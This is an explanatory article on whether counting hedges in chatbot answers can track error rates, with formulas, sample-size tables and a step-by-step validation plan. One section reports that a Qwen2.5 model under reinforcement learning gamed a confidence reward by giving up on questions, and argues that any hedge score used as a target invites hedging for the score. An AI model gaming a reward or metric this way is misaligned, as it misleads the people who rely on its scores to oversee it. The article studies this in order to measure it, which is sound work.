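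Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, avoid hedges by making uncertain answers vaguer. They sample many answers to a question, group the ones that mean the same thing, and start with the most common group. They then gradually add similar answers and have a model write a claim that covers each larger set. Asked for the largest city in the United States, a model whose answers vary between Los Angeles and New York could answer "a coastal city". They use questions with known answers to determine how vague the claims must be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. With this method, a model of 7 billion parameters made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on a hard question set, but its answers were less specific.

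A hedge count would miss doubt that a model expresses only by leaving out detail, as in "a coastal city". If developers adopt this method, both hedges and errors will become rarer, and an index based on hedges will have less to measure.

### When the hedge score becomes the target

Scoring hedges also gives models an incentive to hedge for the score. Suppose a scoring rule takes off one point for each error without a hedge and $c$ points for each right answer with one. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, hedging costs $cp$ on average and not hedging costs $1-p$. The model does best if it hedges whenever

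$$p < \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If needless hedges carry no penalty ($c=0$), as when a developer counts only unhedged errors, the best policy is to hedge every answer that could be wrong. At $c=0.25$, the model should hedge answers with less than an 80% chance of being right, and at $c=1$, those with less than a 50% chance.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that learned to exploit a reward for stated confidence by giving up on some questions instead of making an educated guess. This is much like deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which the reward used by Damani and colleagues rules out. By the last training step, the model gave up in six of its eight attempts at one question. The researchers picked their examples by hand, so these don't show how common the behaviour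 was.

A subtler risk is that a model learns to hedge well only on the kinds of tasks its training scored. It might hedge carefully on short trivia questions but still write confident errors in long reports. None of these studies has shown this happening with hedges, but few have tested for it. Newspapers have less of this problem, because editors gain nothing from a high or low policy uncertainty index. Developers who train on a hedge score should keep some kinds of questions, and at least one way of measuring hedges, out of training.

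## Building and testing a hedging index: a worked example

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for factual questions and wants an early warning when its error rate rises. People need time to check answers, but a program can count the hedges in every answer with little effort. So the company plots the share of hedged answers each week, much as Baker and colleagues plot the share of newspaper articles about policy uncertainty.

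Whether this works depends on how often the model hedges its wrong answers and its right ones. This example uses the rates Sadi and colleagues measured for unprompted hedges, which were 24.7% for wrong answers and 11.1% for right ones. These rates pool five models and two kinds of question, so the results below illustrate the method but don't predict how any real chatbot would perform.

### How far hedging moves when errors rise

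If a share $e$ of the answers is wrong, the expected share of hedged answers is

$$h = 0.247\,e + 0.111\,(1-e) = 0.111 + 0.136\,e$$

A model that is never wrong would hedge 11.1% of its answers, and a model that is always wrong would hedge 24.7%, a difference of less than 14 percentage points. If the error rate increases from 40% to 60%, hedging rises only from about 16.5% to 19.3%.

A change that small is easy to miss among random variation. Suppose the company compares two weeks with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and catches a real change 80% of the time (its power). The number of answers it needs in each week is

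$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{h_1(1-h_1) + h_2(1-h_2)}{(h_2 - h_1)^2}$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the hedging rates in the two weeks. The same formula gives the number of answers needed if people mark them right or wrong, with error rates in place of hedging rates.

| Rise in error rate | Rise in hedging | Answers per week, counting hedges | Answers per week, marking by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 45% | 16.5% to 17.2% | 47,600 | 1,530 |
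| 40% to 50% | 16.5% to 17.9% | 12,100 | 385 |
| 40% to 60% | 16.5% to 19.3% | 3,100 | 95 |

Marking 95 random answers a week is therefore as good as counting hedges in 3,100. Marking is the better choice for a small service, but a popular chatbot gives millions of answers a week, so it easily has 3,100 to count.

These figures assume the answers are independent. If the answers come in conversations of ten, and hedging has a correlation of 0.1 within a conversation, the company needs 1.9 times as many answers, or about 5,900.

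Even if the error rate never changes, 52 weekly tests at the 5% level also produce two or three false alarms a year. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 tasks and checked the results after every task. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Confidence sequences, which are intervals designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

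### Estimating the error rate from the hedging rate

The company can also turn the formula around and estimate the error rate itself:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{h - 0.111}{0.136}$$

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. They use it to estimate how many people have a disease from the share who test positive. *From case counts to probability sampling* applies it to weekly test results in a simulated pandemic, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade answers. Here, a wrong answer corresponds to having the disease, and a hedge corresponds to a positive test. Hedges appear in 24.7% of wrong answers and are absent from 88.9% of right ones.

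The raw share of hedged answers must be corrected before it can be used to estimate the error rate. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows that counting a classifier's positives gives the true proportion at only one value, which is 12.8% for these hedging rates. At any higher error rate, the share of hedged answers underestimates the error rate.

A simpler method misses almost all of a change in the error rate. In the same data, 64% of hedged answers and 40.2% of unhedged ones were wrong. If the company multiplied each week's hedged and unhedged shares by those two figures and added the results, its estimate would rise only from 44.1% to 44.8% when the true error rate rose from 40% to 60%. This happens because the two figures depend on the old error rate, and at an error rate of 60% they would be 77% and 56%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*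 (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares several corrections in this way. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the error rate changes, provided the two hedging rates stay the same.

The estimate is noisy because dividing by 0.136 multiplies every random error in $h$ by more than seven. With 3,100 answers, its margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. The two hedging rates are also uncertain, since they come from only 518 wrong answers and 651 right ones, and including that uncertainty widens the margin to about 18 points. Counting hedges in more answers can't bring it below about 15 points, whereas the error rate of the 1,169 marked answers is known to within 3 points.

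Correcting for a test's errors can give an imprecise estimate even when the test is good. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) work through a survey in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant people in East Africa tested positive for HIV. The test detected 94% of infections and was negative for 97% of uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the test's validation study included only 32 uninfected people.

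Lee and colleagues work out when correcting an easily obtained signal is better than spending the same effort on marking answers by hand. If the signal is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, it must be correct at least 85% of the time to be the better choice, even with unlimited unmarked answers. None of the seven judge models they tried on one set of human preferences was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set. By their formula, at an error rate of 40%, hedges need about 30 times as many marked answers as direct marking to reach the same precision.

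Using hedges can save the company work, but only if the two rates don't change. It could then measure them once instead of marking new answers every week.

### When the hedging rates shift

Sadi and colleagues' own data contain this kind of shift between the complete and incomplete questions. The formula gives the following results for each:

| Questions | Share hedged | Estimated error rate | Actual error rate |
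|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 13.8% | 20% | 39% |
| Incomplete | 22.1% | 81% | 52% |

The estimate correctly shows an increase, but of 61 points when the actual increase was 13. Models hedged more on incomplete questions whether their answers were right or wrong, and the formula attributes all the extra hedging to errors. Random noise probably accounts for part of the gap, but hedging on right answers doubled, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

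In general, if the rates for wrong and right answers move by $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{right}}$, the estimate is off by

$$\frac{e\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}} + (1-e)\,\Delta_{\text{right}}}{0.136}$$

Ameur and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for judge models. If the chatbot starts hedging one percentage point more on everything, the estimated error rate rises by about 7 points. With a million answers a week, random error is only about half a point, so a large operator's estimate would be very precise but could easily be wrong.

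A new model version can distort the estimate more than that. Nemotron 3 Super hedged 17.5% of its wrong answers and Gemma 4 hedged 39.2%. Suppose both are wrong 40% of the time and both hedge 11.1% of their right answers, which is a guess. If the company switches from Nemotron to Gemma, hedging rises from 13.7% to 22.3% and the estimated error rate from 19% to 83%. Two versions of the same model would probably differ less.

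If the hedging rate falls below 11.1% or rises above 24.7%, the formula gives an error rate below zero or above 100%, which means that the rates it uses no longer apply. Edwards and colleagues recommend the same check for medical tests. But those rates can change a lot before this check detects it.

Research on quantification studies how to estimate proportions from imperfect classifiers. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, point out that a classifier can label most individual texts correctly and still give badly biased proportions. Their own method gives roughly unbiased proportions even when the best available classifier is poor. Hedges that classify individual errors poorly might therefore still help estimate a model's overall error rate.

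These methods need words to keep the same meaning in the marked texts and the new ones, even when the proportions change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that most tests of these methods change only the proportions, which is the easy case. *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (Jerzak, King and Strezhnev, 2022) found that estimating proportions directly, without classifying single texts, works less well when the meaning of language changes between the two sets. An update that makes a chatbot use "probably" more casually changes the word's meaning in this way.

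One remedy is to measure separate hedging rates for each kind of question, but this requires many marked answers. In a simulation of judge models, Ameur and colleagues divided tasks into 48 kinds and required at least five marked successes and five marked failures in each. With 600 marked tasks, only 21% of the work they wanted to evaluate fell into a kind with enough data. With 4,800 marked tasks, that share rose to 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points.

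Marking a random 12% of the new tasks gave an average error of about 2 points. Another of their simulations compared four agents. In that simulation, a single correction was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts, while random marking kept the bias below 0.3 points.

Hedges can slightly reduce the number of randomly chosen answers that need marking. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy (2026)* notes that the number of labels a signal saves depends on its quality. For a simple adjustment, the fraction saved is about the square of the correlation between signal and error. In these data, the correlation for hedges is 0.18, so the company could mark 97 answers instead of 100.

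### Why the average can look so much better than the single hedge

Suppose, generously, that the two hedging rates never change. The true error rate varies from week to week around 45%, with a standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of 8 points, and the company counts hedges in $n$ answers a week. The correlation between the weekly hedging rate and the weekly error rate is then

$$\frac{0.136\,\sigma_e}{\sqrt{(0.136\,\sigma_e)^2 + h(1-h)/n}}$$

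This is 0.28 with 100 answers a week, 0.67 with 1,000, and 0.97 with 20,000. The hedges are equally uninformative in all three cases. A single answer may have or lack a hedge for dozens of reasons. Averaging over thousands of answers cancels most of them and leaves the small part that depends on errors.

In an average week, 65% of the hedged answers would be wrong, and so would 41% of the unhedged ones. A user who sees a chart with a correlation of 0.97 might well mistakenly conclude that a hedged answer is almost certainly wrong and an unhedged one is safe.

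Newspaper data show a similar effect. Keith and colleagues found that the ten-newspaper index correlated at 0.57 with expected stock market volatility, compared with at most 0.37 for the same keywords in the *New York Times* alone. The economists rely mainly on such correlations between series as evidence, even though the keywords often misclassify single articles. They can accept those errors because nobody uses the index to judge one article, whereas chatbot users read one answer at a time.

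Two variables can also be correlated across groups without being linked among individuals. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) compared individual and group correlations in the 1930 American census. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for the nine regions of the country. The correlation between being born abroad and being illiterate was 0.118 for individuals but -0.619 for regions, presumably because immigrants tended to settle where literacy was high. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, an epidemiology paper, gives a small invented data set in which the correlation is 0.998 for group averages and about zero for individuals.

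The company's data could show the same reversal. In the earlier invented example, a model hedged 42% of its medical answers and got 16% wrong, and hedged 13% of its geography answers and got 34% wrong. In weeks with more medical questions, hedging goes up and errors go down, so the weekly hedging and error rates have a correlation of -1, even though within each topic the model hedges more on the questions it is more likely to get wrong.

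A correlation also doesn't measure how large the changes are. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes a classifier trained on Reddit data from 2019 and applied to later years, and a monitor that estimated the classifier's uncertainty without marked answers. The monitor's rank correlation with the true error rate was 0.90, though over only five years. But the error rate more than doubled, from 15.3% to 34.5%, while the monitor rose only from 0.241 to 0.268. Anyone watching the monitor would have needed to know in advance that a rise of 0.027 was serious. On Telegram data, the monitor fell slightly after March while errors kept rising.

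### Testing the index step by step

The company should write down what would count as failure before it looks at any results. A full test has eight steps.

1. **Define the claim unit.** For a short factual reply the unit can be the whole answer, and for a long one it should be each claim that someone could check. Refusals and requests for clarification need their own category. Two people then divide the same 100 replies into claims and decide which claim each hedge qualifies. If they often disagree, the hedging rate depends on who does the counting, and there is little point in going further.

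2. **Audit the hedge detector.** People code a random sample of answers, both flagged and unflagged. A program that finds 69% of the hedged answers and falsely flags 2% of the others shrinks the range of the index from 13.6 points to 9.1. Detecting the rise from 40% to 60% then takes about 5,700 answers a week instead of 3,100. The company can live with that if it has enough answers. It can't live with a detector whose recall changes from month to month, because that would look like a change in the model.

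3. **Mark a random sample for correctness.** Reviewers will want to concentrate on hedged answers, which is acceptable only if the company corrects for it. Suppose 18% of a week's answers are hedged, and reviewers mark 300 hedged and 300 unhedged ones, finding 195 and 135 errors. The raw error rate is 55%, but the correct estimate is 0.18 × 65% + 0.82 × 45%, or 48.6%. A language model can do some of the marking if it is independent of the chatbot. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), a judge without the answer key agreed with it on 91% of cases. Using the chatbot's own most common answer as the key was much worse, because it recorded confident errors as successes. The index fails here if the gap in hedging between right and wrong answers disappears when a second person marks them.

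4. **Test whether detector errors depend on correctness.** This is the economists' check that their keyword errors were unrelated to economic growth, applied to single answers. With 300 unhedged right answers and 300 unhedged wrong ones, and false alarms on about 3% of each, the company can measure the difference to within 2.7 points. If false alarms are 5 points more common on wrong answers, over a third of the 13.6-point gap could come from the program.

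5. **Estimate discrimination and calibration with question and model effects.** One way to test discrimination is to fit

   $$\text{logit}\,P(\text{hedge}) = a + b \cdot \text{wrong} + u_{\text{question}} + v_{\text{model}}$$

   to repeated answers from several models, where $u$ and $v$ allow each question and each model its own tendency to attract hedges. Questions differ enormously. In Sadi and colleagues' model of errors, a question one standard deviation harder than an even bet would be wrong about 94% of the time. If $b$ is close to zero, hedges only mark hard questions. The index would then rise when users ask harder questions but miss an update that makes the model worse at the same ones, which may be the failure the company most wants to catch. For calibration, the company estimates each week's error rate from hedges and compares it with the marked sample. A persistent gap counts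 against the index even if the two series rise and fall together.

6. **Compare it with other measures.** On 100 trivia questions, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the confidence two models stated, and 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three more samples. The models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are rough, but hedges at 0.57 are a long way behind. Stated confidence has its own instability: asking for it in equivalent words moved 4% to 9% of answers across a cut-off of 0.8. Hand-marking belongs in the comparison as well. If marking 95 answers costs less than maintaining the detector, the company has no reason to build the index.

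7. **Test it on new topics and a new model version.** The company leaves one topic out when it measures the two hedging rates, estimates that topic's error rate from its hedges, and compares the result with marked answers. It repeats this for every topic. It also puts the same questions to the old and new versions of the model before switching. If the estimates miss by more than the rise the company wants to detect, the index can't do its job. Hedging phrases kept neither their accuracy nor their order from one question set to another, so this is the step the index is most likely to fail.

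8. **Report coverage along with error.** Coverage is the share of questions the model answers at all. When Sadi and colleagues removed information from their questions, coverage fell from 98.3% to 66.3%. The answers they did get were wrong more often, but the share of all questions that ended in a wrong answer fell from 38.5% to 34.5%. Either result alone would mislead. A hedging rate that drops because the model now declines the questions it used to hedge is not evidence of better answers, and an index that can't distinguish the two shouldn't be published by itself.

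### Answers that are hard to mark

Many questions have no answer key. Sadi and colleagues asked 100 opinion questions as well as their factual ones, but left them out of the error rates and coded only whether the replies were balanced. The company can do the same, but it should report what share of the answers it leaves out. Suppose people can't mark 30% of the answers, and 40% of the rest are wrong. Then 28% of all answers are known errors, and the overall error rate could be anything from 28% to 58%. Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting such a range when the data can't narrow it down. Reporting 40% as the overall rate would assume that the unmarked answers resemble the marked ones, and the company would have no evidence for that.

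People sometimes disagree about whether an answer is right, for example when a historical question depends on how one defines a war. A hedge may be the most accurate part of such an answer. If the company requires every answer to be marked right or wrong, it will count some of these hedges as false alarms. To preserve the disagreement, the company can have several people mark each disputed answer and record the share who call it wrong.

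Answer length can also distort an index that counts the answers containing a hedge. Suppose a model hedges 3% of its claims. An answer with one claim has a 3% chance of containing a hedge, while an answer with 20 claims has a 46% chance if the hedges are independent. The index would therefore rise if the model wrote longer answers, even if it still hedged 3% of its claims. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be right, a 20-claim answer has only a 36% chance of being entirely right.

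Counting claims instead of answers fixes the calculation, but it doesn't make the hedges any better at tracking errors. Among 100 claims from biographies, Meyer and colleagues found only a modest gap in stated confidence between claims that sources supported and claims that sources contradicted. Claims in one answer also tend to be wrong together, as when a model confuses two people with the same name, so 1,000 claims from 50 biographies provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent claims.

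The company can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. If a user asks in March whether interest rates will fall by December, that takes nine months. The company should record each result under the week in which the model wrote the forecast, and revise that week's published error rate as results come in, much as statistical agencies revise their figures for economic growth. Most of the forecasts that resolve first are short-term ones, which may be easier, so early error rates will probably be too low.

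Forecasts also need different scoring, because even a perfect forecaster would hedge nearly everything. That would raise the hedging rate for right and wrong forecasts alike and push up the error rate estimated by the index formula. The company should keep forecasts out of the main index, convert their wording to probabilities, and compute the Brier score.
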